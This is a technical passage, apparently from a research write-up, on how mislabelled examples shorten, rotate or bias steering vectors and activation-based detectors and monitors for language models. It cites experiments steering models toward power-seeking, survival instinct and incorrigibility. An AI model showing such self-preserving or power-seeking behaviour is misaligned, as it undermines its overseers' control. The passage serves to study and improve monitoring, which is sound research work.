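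Square loss can fail on clean labels too. Van Rooyen and colleagues showed that, without an intercept, it misclassifies half of Long and Servedio's original four examples whenever γ is below 1/12, while the mean difference classifies them all correctly. They also give an example of the reverse, with positives at (1, 2) and (1, −4) and a negative at (−1, 1). Least squares gives the weights (1, 0) and classifies all three correctly. The mean difference points along (1, −1) and misclassifies (1, 2) with a threshold of zero. Changing the threshold to −1.5 fixes this, because the positives score −1 and 5 and the negative scores −2.

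These datasets are artificial. Long and Servedio note that the unhinged loss gives reasonable accuracy on natural data. They relate it to a form of naive Bayes classification that assumes equal variance in every direction. If the variance within the classes is equal in every direction, the mean difference and Fisher's discriminant point the same way, so the mean difference separates the classes equally well.

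### Results on ordinary datasets

Van Rooyen and colleagues also compared the losses on standard machine-learning datasets. The table gives the AUC with 0%, 20% and 40% of the training labels flipped.

| Dataset | Logistic loss | Square loss | Unhinged loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 7 | 1.00, 0.97, 0.75 | 1.00, 0.99, 0.76 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| DNA splice sites | 0.99, 0.97, 0.78 | 1.00, 0.98, 0.78 | 0.91, 0.90, 0.84 |
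| Radar signals (ionosphere) | 0.87, 0.78, 0.60 | 0.93, 0.82, 0.62 | 0.79, 0.79, 0.75 |
| Housing | 0.85, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.83, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.31, 0.32, 0.32 |

Label flips barely reduce the accuracy of the unhinged loss, but its accuracy is often lower to begin with. On the splice data, its classification error with clean labels is 19%, compared with 4% for the logistic loss. It becomes more accurate than the logistic loss only somewhere between 30% and 40% noise.

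On the housing data, the unhinged loss ranks examples worse than chance even with clean labels. Class imbalance is the likely cause, since only about 7% of the examples are positive. The unhinged loss gives the mean operator, and with so few positives, the mean of the negatives dominates it. A difference of group means would not have this problem. The digits are the only dataset in the table with balanced classes, so they are the only direct test of the mean difference. On the digits, the mean difference beats the other methods by a wide margin.

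Sampling error probably causes most of the trained classifiers' deterioration, rather than the effect that Long and Servedio discovered. With unlimited data, random flips can't change the direction of the square-loss vector, yet at 40% noise it does about as badly as the logistic one on every dataset in the table. The classifiers in the constructed example had almost no regularisation, and if the same was true here, a stronger penalty would probably have closed much of the gap.

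### Probes on language models

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of noisy labels on language-model activations in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each text, they took Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activation on the last token. They randomly flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, in eleven equal steps, and measured the AUC on test sets with unaltered labels.

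They compared logistic regression on the activations, with a penalty on the squared length of the weights, to probes that used a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that represents each activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each task, they chose the 128 features whose means differed most between the labelled classes, then trained a logistic probe on them with an L1 penalty. On average, the sparse-autoencoder probes offered no meaningful improvement at any noise level, and they performed worse as the noise increased. A repeat with Llama-3.1-8B had the same overall result.

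Random flips probably did little to bias the choice of features, since they shrink every difference in means by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged on average. With few examples, sampling error could still rank irrelevant features too high. The L1 penalty may also have been a disadvantage, given Long and Servedio's result, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

Kantamneni and colleagues did not test a mean difference as a probe, so their results don't show whether it would have beaten logistic regression. They used validation data to choose among ten penalty strengths, which lets a probe move towards the mean difference when that works better, but even their strongest penalty may have been too weak to reach it. If they used the common convention of adding the penalty to the sum of the losses, their strongest setting with 1,024 examples corresponds to λ ≈ 98. That is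 well below the 3,600 that guarantees an exact match with the mean difference for the hinge loss on activations with 3,584 entries of typical size 1.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found naturally occurring label errors in CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. The researchers trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. Logistic regression, the 128-feature probe and a single feature that responds to ungrammatical text had about the same accuracy overall, but on the sentences whose original labels were apparently wrong, the single feature did best and logistic regression worst. Logistic regression had apparently learned some of the labellers' mistakes, which is possible only if those mistakes follow a pattern. A mean difference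 would also pick up such a pattern, since it is robust only to random errors.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare mean differences with trained probes on language-model activations under flipped labels. The closest is in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, where Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested detectors of spam and dishonesty. They compared logistic probes and several other types with a method that scores an activation by its cosine similarity to the positive mean minus its cosine similarity to the negative mean. They varied the number of positive examples but did not flip any labels, and they left mean-difference and Fisher probes to future work.

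## Steering with a vector built from mislabelled examples

Steering adds αΔ to a model's activations, so the strength of the push depends on both the multiplier α and the length of the vector Δ. If label errors at a fixed rate shrink the vector to 0.6 of its clean length, a multiplier of 1 has the same effect as a multiplier of 0.6 with the clean vector. Raising the multiplier to 1.67 restores the full push. A change in the vector's direction is harder to repair, because part of the push is then unrelated to the trait, and a larger multiplier increases that part too.

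### Fixed, rescaled and retuned multipliers

Scaling every vector to length 1 before steering cancels the shortening. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this, and *PERSONA* (2026), a system that adjusts a model's personality from one conversation turn to the next, does it by default.

Another convention is to scale all the vectors in a study to the same length. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, point out that the steering of one trait then depends on which other traits the study includes. Label errors in one trait's examples would therefore affect the steering of the other traits too. Suppose the common length is the average length of six vectors, each of length 10. If swapped pairs shorten one of them to 4, the average falls to 9, and the push for all six behaviours drops by 10%.

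Ogasawara and colleagues instead test each vector to find its working range. For power-seeking in Llama 2 7B Chat, the score levelled off below a multiplier of about −0.6 and peaked at about 0.5, so they relabelled those two multipliers −1 and 1. A vector 0.6 times as long would reach the same two points at multipliers of about −1 and 0.83, which would also be relabelled −1 and 1. Relabelling would therefore cancel the shortening, provided the search covered a wide enough range of multipliers.

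They also propose a method that moves each activation to a chosen position along the trait direction, instead of pushing all activations by the same amount. In its basic form, a setting of 1 moves an activation to the mean position of the positive examples, and a setting of −1 moves it to that of the negative examples. Label errors shift these targets even though the method uses a unit vector. In the running example, the clean class means lie at 7.8 and 2.8 along the trait direction. If 40% of the positive group is mislabelled and the negative group is clean, a setting of 1 moves activations to 5.8 instead of 7.8, while a setting of −1 still moves them to 2.8. If all the errors are in the negative group, only the target for −1 shifts. With ordinary steering, errors in either group would weaken the push equally in both directions.

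Retuning the multiplier works less well at high error rates because it also magnifies the sampling error. When 40% of the pairs are swapped, it does so by a factor of five. With 800 pairs that scatter widely (q = 31), the error perpendicular to Δ is about 0.2 times as long as Δ before retuning and about as long as Δ afterwards. With 800 well-aligned pairs (q = 1.1), it is only 0.19 times as long as Δ after retuning.

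Patterned errors are worse. In the earlier example of a labeller swayed by tone, the clean vector was (2, 0) and the noisy one was (1.2, 0.8). Raising the multiplier until the push along the trait returns to 2 gives (2, 1.33), so the model also sounds more confident than it would at the original multiplier. A score that measures only the trait would not show this change in tone.

The test questions used for retuning may also be mislabelled. If a random share ρ of them have their answers swapped, the average score shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ at every multiplier. The best multiplier stays the same, but a small test set makes it harder to find.

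### How much of the effect a shorter vector loses

A 40% weaker push does not necessarily reduce the steering effect by 40%. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed steering with mean differences in a simplified language model. They proved that the probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve as the multiplier increases, and they found mostly the same shape in real models. Very large multipliers make the output independent of the prompt.

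How much a shorter vector weakens steering depends on how strong the steering was to begin with. Suppose the share of answers showing a trait follows a standard logistic curve as steering strength increases, from 5% without steering to 95% with the full-length vector. At the same multiplier, a vector 0.6 times as long would raise the share to only 64%. If the full-length vector instead raised it to 99.9%, the shorter one would still reach 95%.

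*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) measures steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to the model's average preference for the matching answer at different multipliers. In the range where the response is linear, shortening the vector to 0.6 of its length also reduces the slope to 0.6 of its value. A behaviour with badly labelled examples would then look hard to steer.

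The vector's length doesn't show which of the two is true. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between steering quality and the separation between positive and negative activations. Braun, however, found that behaviours that were easier to steer had longer pair differences. For a single behaviour and a fixed multiplier, the vector's length still determines the size of the push, but a researcher can't tell from length alone how large the multiplier should be.

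### Swapped pairs and random text in three models

Anderson and colleagues measured how label errors affect steering when the multiplier is fixed. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct on six behaviours from Anthropic's evaluation datasets: coordination with other AIs, preference for immediate rewards, power-seeking, wealth-seeking, survival instinct and incorrigibility. Each dataset had 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that matched the behaviour and one that did not. They built the vectors from 800 of these answer pairs and tested them on the other 200.

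For each model and behaviour, they first tried multipliers from −2 to 2 with the clean vector. They chose the largest multiplier at which the score was still rising and used it with every corrupted vector. They averaged the results over three random choices of which pairs to swap or replace with random text.

The main score is the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other answer, averaged over the test questions. Logits are the numbers a model computes for each possible next token before converting them to probabilities.

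Random text had little effect on steering for most models and behaviours, even when it made up 40% of the data. Swaps did more damage, lowering the score substantially for most behaviours once they exceeded 20%. The researchers describe steering as mostly robust when 10% to 20% of the data is corrupt.

A shorter vector would produce this pattern if the response to steering flattens near the chosen multiplier. It probably does, because the researchers picked the multiplier at the top of the range where the response rises. Suppose the gain from steering follows a parabola that starts at zero and peaks at that multiplier. A vector shortened to a fraction k of its length then keeps 1 − (1 − k)² of the gain. The table applies this formula to the lengths that theory predicts.

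| Pairs corrupted | Length kept, swaps | Gain kept, swaps | Length kept, random text | Gain kept, random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

On this curve, replacing 40% of the pairs with random text does only as much harm as swapping 20% of them. The parabola is an illustration, and the real curves differ between behaviours, but it suggests that the multiplier affects how many pairs can be swapped or replaced with little harm. At half the chosen multiplier, where the curve is steeper, swapping 20% of the pairs would leave 0.68 of the gain instead of 0.84.

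Anderson and colleagues repeated the measurements with other scores. The share of questions on which the model preferred the matching answer gave mostly the same results, with more noise. They also removed the answer choices, let the Llama model answer freely, and had a second language model rate from 0 to 10 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. These ratings broadly agreed with the logit score but were noisier, perhaps partly because they covered only 100 test questions.

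The researchers tested whether steering damaged the Llama model's general ability by running the steered model on TinyMMLU, a set of 100 four-choice questions covering many subjects. Corrupting the training pairs barely changed the results. The researchers conclude that the corrupted vectors don't push activations outside their normal range.

We would expect this from a shorter vector. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for their simplified model that, for small multipliers, the damage to next-token prediction grows with the square of the added vector's length, and they observed the same pattern in real models. By that rule, a vector shortened to 0.6 of its length would do 0.36 of the damage at the same multiplier. A good TinyMMLU result is therefore not evidence that a vector still steers well.

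The experiments used only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, where the model chooses between two answers. The researchers also chose behaviours that vectors built from correctly labelled examples steer well. Braun found that vectors for such behaviours become stable with fewer examples, so behaviours that are harder to steer may tolerate fewer labelling errors.

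The fixed multiplier is also somewhat artificial, since tuning it on the clean vector requires clean data. A researcher with only noisy data would either tune it on the noisy vector, which should reduce the harm, or use a default such as 1, which may lie on a steeper part of the curve.

### The measured lengths

Anderson and colleagues compared each corrupted vector with the clean one by calculating the cosine between them and the projected length, which is the length of the corrupted vector's component along the clean one. The formulas derived earlier predict that the projected length falls to 1 − 2ρ times the clean vector's length when a share ρ of the pairs is swapped, and to 1 − c times that length when random text replaces a share c.

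For swaps, the prediction is precise even with only 800 pairs. If σ is the standard deviation of the pair differences along the clean vector, the projected length should vary between runs by about 2σ√(ρ(1 − ρ)/m), where m is the number of pairs and ρ is the fraction swapped. If 20% of the 800 pairs are swapped and σ equals the clean vector's length, the projected length should be 0.6 ± 0.03 times the clean vector's length.

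The paper graphs the measured lengths without listing their values, so they can be compared with theory only qualitatively, but their order matches the prediction. For the other behaviours and models, much as for survival instinct, swaps shortened the vector more than random text did, and neither changed its direction much.

Random text lowered the cosine slightly more than swaps did, even though swaps leave a shorter vector, which sampling error should turn more easily. This is probably because the two answers in a real pair follow the same question, so their difference varies little from pair to pair, while two random strings share almost nothing. At 30% corruption, random text should turn the vector more than swaps if the differences between random strings scatter about 2.8 times as widely as those between matched answers. That seems plausible for questions where the two versions differ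 only in the answer.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that shortening the vector appears to do less harm than changing its angle, and that swaps would have almost no effect on steering if the multiplier were retuned. They don't report testing this. The formulas support it for well-aligned pairs, but if the pairs are widely scattered, the larger sampling error at high swap rates would still make steering worse.

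### Ten times as much data

Swaps did about as much harm in the rerun with 8,068 training pairs, but results varied much less between runs. This suggests that swaps do harm because they shorten the vector, not because of sampling error. The next table shows what theory predicts for widely scattered pairs (q = 31), where sampling error matters most.

| Pairs swapped | Length kept, either size | Cosine with Δ, 800 pairs | Cosine with Δ, 8,068 pairs |
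|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

The smaller variation between runs is also expected, because the random part of both the vector's length and its angle should shrink by a factor of about three.

Anderson and colleagues use the rerun mainly to show that small datasets are not the only reason their repair methods fall short. Their results also suggest that swaps do most of their harm by shortening the vector, though this is an inference. It fits the small change in cosine at 800 pairs and Braun and colleagues' finding that vectors built from 200 to 500 examples were nearly identical. Anderson and colleagues swapped pairs at random, so a systematic change in the vector's direction is unlikely.

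The evidence is still limited because the rerun used expanded datasets for only two behaviours. A more direct test would retune the multiplier for each corrupted vector. If the score fell because mislabelling shortened the vector, retuning should restore almost all of the lost score at both dataset sizes.

### How far a vector can turn and still steer

Steering tolerates some rotation of the vector for purely geometric reasons. If a vector of fixed length rotates by an angle θ away from the trait direction, its component along that direction becomes cos θ times its length, and it gains a perpendicular component of sin θ times its length.

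| Turn | Push along the trait | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 |

Turning the steering vector 30 degrees away from the trait direction reduces the push along the trait by only 13%. The overall harm depends mostly on how the sideways push affects the model.

Anderson and colleagues tested how turning a vector affects steering. They added a cluster of artificial points in a random direction in activation space, making up 30% of the training data, and moved it further out until the vector had turned by the angle they wanted. Steering got worse as the angle grew, but it still worked after moderate turns for all the models and behaviours. They describe this as a cone of directions that steer effectively. The results don't give a reliable cut-off angle, because there were only three trials at each angle, the error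 bars were often wide, and in some cases turning the vector raised the average score.

This test may also exaggerate the harm from a given angle. If the artificial points contain none of the trait, the component along Δ stays at 0.7 of the clean vector's length at every angle, so a larger angle requires a longer sideways component. At 60 degrees, the sideways component would be 1.2 times as long as the clean vector. A labelling error that turns a vector by 60 degrees while shortening it would push the model sideways much less.

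Vectors built with different prompt formats are further evidence for a wide cone. Braun and colleagues found cosines as low as 0.07 between such vectors, yet all seven formats strengthened the intended behaviour on average and none clearly beat the others. This is possible because two perpendicular vectors can each lie 45 degrees from the direction that produces the behaviour, on opposite sides, so that each has 71% of its length along that direction. However, the results were averages over many questions, and on about a third of the test samples, steering moved the model away from the intended answer.

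Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that steering tolerates far larger changes to the vector's direction. They built vectors for five traits, such as politeness and formality, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 standard deviations on average. How far this turns the original vector depends on its length, which they do not give. If that length were 10, the vector would turn by less than 6 degrees.

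In a second test in the same paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector of equal length to the original steering vector. This turned the steering vector by 45 degrees but left its component along the trait unchanged. The added vector moved the next-token logits between 0.54 and 1.05 times as far as the original steering had, so it clearly affected the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the original vector with a random one of the same length. But replacement both removes the original vector's effect and adds a new one. If the logits responded equally to every direction, that difference alone would give a ratio of 0.71. The Qwen results, 0.67 to 0.73, are very close to this. Only the Llama results, 0.47 to 0.68, suggest that perpendicular directions matter less.

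A small change in a steering vector's direction can have a large effect. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for the directions in which a small change to the steering vector has the most erratic effect on the model's next token. They then removed the mean-difference vector's component along the 15 most sensitive directions. This component made up 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so removing it turned the vector by at most about 13 degrees. Next-token measures barely changed, but open-ended answers followed the intended behaviour better in all 25 conditions, across three tasks and three models. Steering with the removed component alone moved the model the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs.

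Azizi and colleagues built each vector from just 20 pairs, so some of the harmful component may have been sampling error. Even so, the result shows that a cosine of 0.97 with the clean vector does not guarantee similar behaviour.

The effect of mislabelled examples therefore depends on which way they turn the vector as well as how far. If random error were spread evenly over 3,584 dimensions, only about 0.4% of its squared length would fall in the 15 most sensitive directions. Real activations vary unevenly, so the share could be larger, but it would still differ between datasets. A labeller with a consistent bias turns the vector the same way every time, and the model may be very sensitive to that direction.

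## Detecting a trait with a vector built from mislabelled examples

Mislabelled training examples can leave a detector's ranking of the texts intact and still put its threshold in the wrong place.

Shortening the vector multiplies every score by the same positive number, so the ranking and the AUC stay the same. If the code divides the vector by its length, the scores don't change either. Without that step, a vector 0.6 times as long lowers a text's score from 10 to 6, and a threshold of 8 chosen for the longer vector would miss that text.

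### How rotation lowers the AUC

Suppose both classes are normally distributed with the same variance in every direction, and let d′ be the distance between their means in standard deviations. Along a direction at an angle θ to Δ, the mean scores are only d′cos θ standard deviations apart. The score of a random positive minus that of a random negative then has mean d′cos θ and variance 2. The chance that this difference is above zero is

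AUC = Φ(d′cos θ/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the threshold wrongly flags 1% of negatives, the detector catches a share Φ(d′cos θ − 2.33) of the positives. The table uses d′ = 3.

| Turn | AUC | Positives caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 75% |
| 15° | 0.98 | 72% |
| 30° | 0.97 | 61% |
| 45° | 0.93 | 42% |
| 60° | 0.86 | 20% |
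| 75° | 0.71 | 6% |

The 225-dimensional example with 1,000 training examples also has d′ = 3. Using the cosines from the earlier formula, its AUC is 0.98 with correct labels and 0.97, 0.95 and 0.87 when 20%, 30% and 40% of labels are wrong. The share of trait examples caught at a 1% false-alarm rate falls faster, from 70% to 63%, 51% and 23%.

A real monitor can also rank cases well but miss many of them at a set threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested a monitor for language-model agents that combined activations with observable signals. On one dataset it had an AUC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%.

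When variance is uneven, the angle is a poor guide to the AUC. For a direction w and a within-class covariance matrix Σ, the general formula is

AUC = Φ(w·Δ/√(2wᵀΣw))

In the uneven version of the example, one direction perpendicular to Δ has a variance of 125. The cosines are still about 0.95 with correct labels and 0.78 with 30% errors. But if the sampling error along the high-variance direction is one standard deviation, the AUCs are only about 0.78 with correct labels and 0.63 with 30% errors.

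Rotating a direction can also reduce detection accuracy less than the equal-variance formula predicts. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) computed mean-difference directions for harmful requests in four families of small models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for each direction. Llorente-Saguer then used each base model's direction to detect harmful requests in the instruction-tuned version. In three families, the two versions' directions were 17 to 39 degrees apart, and using the base model's direction lowered the AUC by at most 0.01.

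In the fourth family, Gemma-3, the directions were 73 degrees apart. The AUC fell from 0.979 to 0.922, whereas the equal-variance formula predicts a fall to about 0.72. Uneven variance could explain the difference, as could the test prompts, some of which came from datasets not used to compute the directions. Even with this smaller fall in AUC, the share of harmful requests caught at a 1% false-alarm rate dropped from 75% to 18%. These rotations came from changing the model rather than mislabelling examples, so the results show the effect of rotation but don't directly test label errors.

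### Where the threshold lands

A simple threshold lies midway between the mean scores of the two labelled groups. With contamination rates a and b, the midpoint of the noisy means is

(μ₊ + μ₋)/2 + (b − a)Δ/2

If both groups have the same contamination rate, as with swapped pairs, the midpoint doesn't move. If the positive group is more contaminated, the midpoint moves towards the negative class and the detector raises more false alarms. If the negative group is more contaminated, the midpoint moves towards the positive class and the detector misses more positives. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, contaminating 40% of the positive group alone lowers the midpoint threshold from 5.3 to 4.3 without changing the direction.

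This error is especially likely with rare traits. The judge described earlier found all 100 positives among 2,000 texts but also flagged 95 negatives, so a is 49% and b is 0. With d′ = 3 and enough data to get the direction right, the threshold moves 0.73 standard deviations towards the negative class.

| | Clean midpoint | Noisy midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Positives missed | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Negatives flagged | 6.7% | 22% |
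| Flagged texts that show the trait | 42% | 19% |

The judge wrongly flags 5% of negatives, but the detector built from its labels wrongly flags 22%. The AUC is 0.98 in both columns.

Strict judges have the opposite effect. If the classes are the same size and the judge misses 30% of positives but flags only 5% of negatives, the detector's miss rate rises from 6.7% to 10.7% and its false-alarm rate falls to 3.9%.

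A threshold can also be set from a target false-alarm rate, for example at the score that only 1% of labelled negatives exceed. Mislabelled positives have some of the highest scores in the negative group, so even a few of them can make the threshold much higher and cause the detector to miss many more positives. With a perfect direction and d′ = 3, the detector detects 75% of positives if the negative group is clean, 63% if 1% of the group is truly positive, and 20% if 5% is.

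Minimising the balanced error, which is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, gives a threshold that withstands fixed-rate labelling errors. Menon and colleagues showed in 2015 that the balanced error on noisy labels is (1 − a − b) times its true value, plus (a + b)/2, so the threshold that minimises it on noisy labels also minimises it on correct ones. In the rare-trait example, searching for this threshold would recover the clean midpoint, given enough data.

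Menon and colleagues also proved that balanced error is essentially the only measure with this guarantee for arbitrary contamination. Choosing a threshold for another measure generally requires some knowledge of the contamination rates or of how common the trait is. For example, in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents*, Charoenphakdee, Wanvarie and colleagues (2019) labelled documents by keyword matching. Their classifiers could rank documents well, but the default threshold failed. Setting the threshold so that the share of documents flagged matched the known share of positives worked much better.

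### Linear discriminant analysis with unbalanced classes

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) combines Fisher's direction with a threshold that allows for how common each class is. It estimates the class means, the shared covariance and the class sizes from the labels, then flags an activation x if

ln(n₊/n₋) + (x − midpoint)·Σ⁻¹Δ ≥ 0

Cannings and colleagues analysed this rule with unlimited data, for two normally distributed classes that share a covariance matrix and have labels flipped at the same rate. The boundary stays parallel to the best possible one, and the two coincide when the classes are equally common. Otherwise the boundary is shifted, except at one distance between the means for each combination of flip rate and class balance.

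In the paper's first example, 10% of examples are positive, the class means are two standard deviations apart, and 30% of labels are flipped. The best boundary lies 1.1 standard deviations beyond the midpoint, towards the positive class. According to the paper's theorem, the noisy labels move it to 2.0. The classifier then misses 84% of positives instead of 54%, and flags 0.1% of negatives instead of 1.8%. Overall error rises from 7.0% to 8.6%, which is not much better than the 10% from calling every example negative.

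Flipped labels shift the cutoff in two opposing ways. They put so many negatives in the positive group that 79% of it is mislabelled, which moves the midpoint between the group means 0.75 standard deviations towards the negative class. They also bring the group means closer together and widen the groups, so a high score is weaker evidence for the positive class, and it takes a much higher score to outweigh the greater number of negatives. The allowance for class size therefore grows from 1.1 to 2.76 standard deviations, even though the labelled groups are less unequal in size than the true classes. Subtracting the 0.75 shift puts the cutoff about 2.0 standard deviations above the original midpoint.

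Cannings and colleagues ran each simulation 1,000 times and tested the classifiers on correctly labelled data. In the first example, LDA's excess error persisted even with large training sets. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines, which don't assume normally distributed classes, came closer to the lowest possible error as the training set grew. In another simulation with equal classes, LDA also did well with 30% of labels flipped.

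They then tried five-dimensional data with 90% of examples in one class and means three standard deviations apart, where the best possible error was 3.4%. Their formula gives a limiting error for LDA of 3.4% at a flip rate of 10%, 3.8% at 20%, 4.4% at 30% and 4.9% at 40%. The increases look small because the rare class contributes little to overall error. At a flip rate of 40%, LDA misses 47% of that class, compared with 22% for the best boundary.

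### Wrong labels in the test set

Researchers often split one labelled dataset into training and test sets, so both contain label errors. Errors in the test labels can make a good direction appear to detect the trait poorly.

Take a random labelled positive and a random labelled negative. Both labels are right with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), and the detector then ranks the pair correctly as often as its true AUC implies. Both are wrong with probability ab, which reverses the comparison. If only one is wrong, the two texts belong to the same class, and the chance of either scoring higher is one half. Adding up these cases gives

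measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b)(true AUC − 0.5)

Menon and colleagues proved this in 2015, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues derived the same relation in their work on symmetric losses. The same factor shortens the trait direction. When 10% of each group is mislabelled, a detector with a true AUC of 0.97 has a measured AUC of 0.88, and a perfect detector has a measured AUC of 0.90.

The next table uses the earlier case of 1,000 training examples and equal classes. The last column assumes that the test labels are as noisy as the training labels.

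| Labels wrong | AUC on correct test labels | AUC on noisy test labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 40% | 0.87 | 0.57 |

When 40% of the examples are mislabelled, a researcher would probably discard the direction as useless, although its true AUC is 0.87. Most of the apparent decline in AUC comes from errors in the test labels.

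When a trait is rare, a good detector can score poorly even on a test set whose labels are mostly correct. If the judge that wrongly flagged 95 of 1,900 negatives also labels the test set, more than 95% of the test labels are correct, but a perfect detector gets a measured AUC of only 0.76.

Errors in the test set also make low false-alarm rates impossible to confirm. Suppose a detector catches 75% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of negatives. If 10% of the examples in each test group are mislabelled, it appears to catch 68% of positives and wrongly flag 8.4% of negatives. The apparent false-alarm rate is higher because the detector correctly flags most of the positives mislabelled as negatives.

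Classification error follows a similar rule. For symmetric label noise at rate ρ, Cannings and colleagues give the measured error as ρ + (1 − 2ρ) times the true error, regardless of class balance. If 10% of test labels are flipped at random, a true error of 5% is measured as 14%.

When label errors occur at fixed rates, measured AUC and classification error rise linearly with their true values, so the errors don't change which of two detectors does better on average. They do shrink the difference, so detecting it takes a larger test set. In *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) flip known shares of labels to check methods that estimate the best AUC any model could reach on a dataset. If an estimate doesn't fall as the theory requires, that counts against the method.

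### Test errors that depend on the text

The formula for measured AUC assumes that, within each true class, label errors are unrelated to the detector's score. That is doubtful when the labels come from a judge that reads the same text that produced the activation. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* notes more generally that a classifier and its reference labels may err on the same cases if both draw on the same phenomenon. Strongly correlated errors can then make accuracy look too high.

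The best evidence on language models comes from scores that estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer. Researchers test these scores by how well they separate correct answers from wrong ones, and usually use an automatic method to label which answers are correct. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) that labelling errors unrelated to the score pull the AUC towards 0.5 without changing the order of the scores on average. Their main text calls the estimate unbiased, but their derivation shows this bias. Labelling errors related to the score can raise or lower the AUC.

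They found that answer length had this effect when they compared eight uncertainty methods across four models and four datasets, using seven ways of deciding whether an answer was correct. Counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive with real uncertainty methods when correctness depended on word overlap or text similarity to a reference answer, but it came last when a language model judged correctness.

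Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, tested seven uncertainty scores against human labels and labels from automatic judges. In one setting, the best score had an AUC of 0.92 on human labels, which fell by 0.11 on average with the better judges. Random labelling errors could explain this drop, since they shift the AUC most when its true value is far from 0.5. In another setting, the AUC of a useless score rose from 0.49 on human labels to 0.80 with the worst judges, whereas random errors would have left it near 0.5. Each setting had only about 100 answers, so sampling error may account for part of the rise.

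Errors like those of the labeller swayed by tone can badly mislead when the same labeller provides the training and test labels. In one version of this example, tone is three times as strong as the trait in the activations, and 20% of labels are wrong.

| Detector | True AUC | AUC on the labeller's test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean trait direction, (2, 0) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Direction from the labeller's data, (1.2, 2.4) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
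| Tone alone, (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The vector built from mislabelled examples appears to detect the trait better than the clean one because it reproduces labelling mistakes that are also in the test labels. For the same reason, tone alone appears to detect the trait, although tone carries no information about the trait. More test data labelled the same way would make this wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

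## Ways to reduce the damage

Mislabelling can shorten a trait direction, rotate it randomly or rotate it systematically, and most remedies address only one of these effects. Retuning the multiplier or rescaling the vector undoes the shortening. Using more examples reduces the random rotation, but neither step corrects a systematic rotation.

### More examples

With symmetric noise, n examples give the same accuracy as n(1 − 2ρ)² correctly labelled ones, so matching a clean dataset takes 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many examples.

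| Labels wrong | Data needed, relative to clean labels | Examples needed to match 500 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 times | 617 |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 781 |
| 20% | 2.8 times | 1,389 |
| 30% | 6.3 times | 3,125 |
| 40% | 25 times | 12,500 |

Tripling a dataset is cheap if a model writes the answers and a judge labels them, but expensive if people do the labelling.

The multiplier may need retuning after the dataset grows. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, the difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the researchers added examples, yet steering improved. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low multipliers, while those from larger datasets kept improving at higher ones. Sampling error can explain this, because it lengthens a vector without adding to the trait component. In the 225-dimensional example with correct labels, the vector is typically 3.7 long with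 200 examples and 3.0 long with 8,000, but the trait component is 3 in both cases.

### When filtering pays

A filter, such as the judge's score in the persona-vector pipeline, removes some wrong labels at the cost of a smaller dataset. Suppose it drops a share f of the examples and cuts the error rate from ρ to ρ′. If the errors are random, the direction becomes more accurate when

(1 − f)(1 − 2ρ′)² > (1 − 2ρ)²

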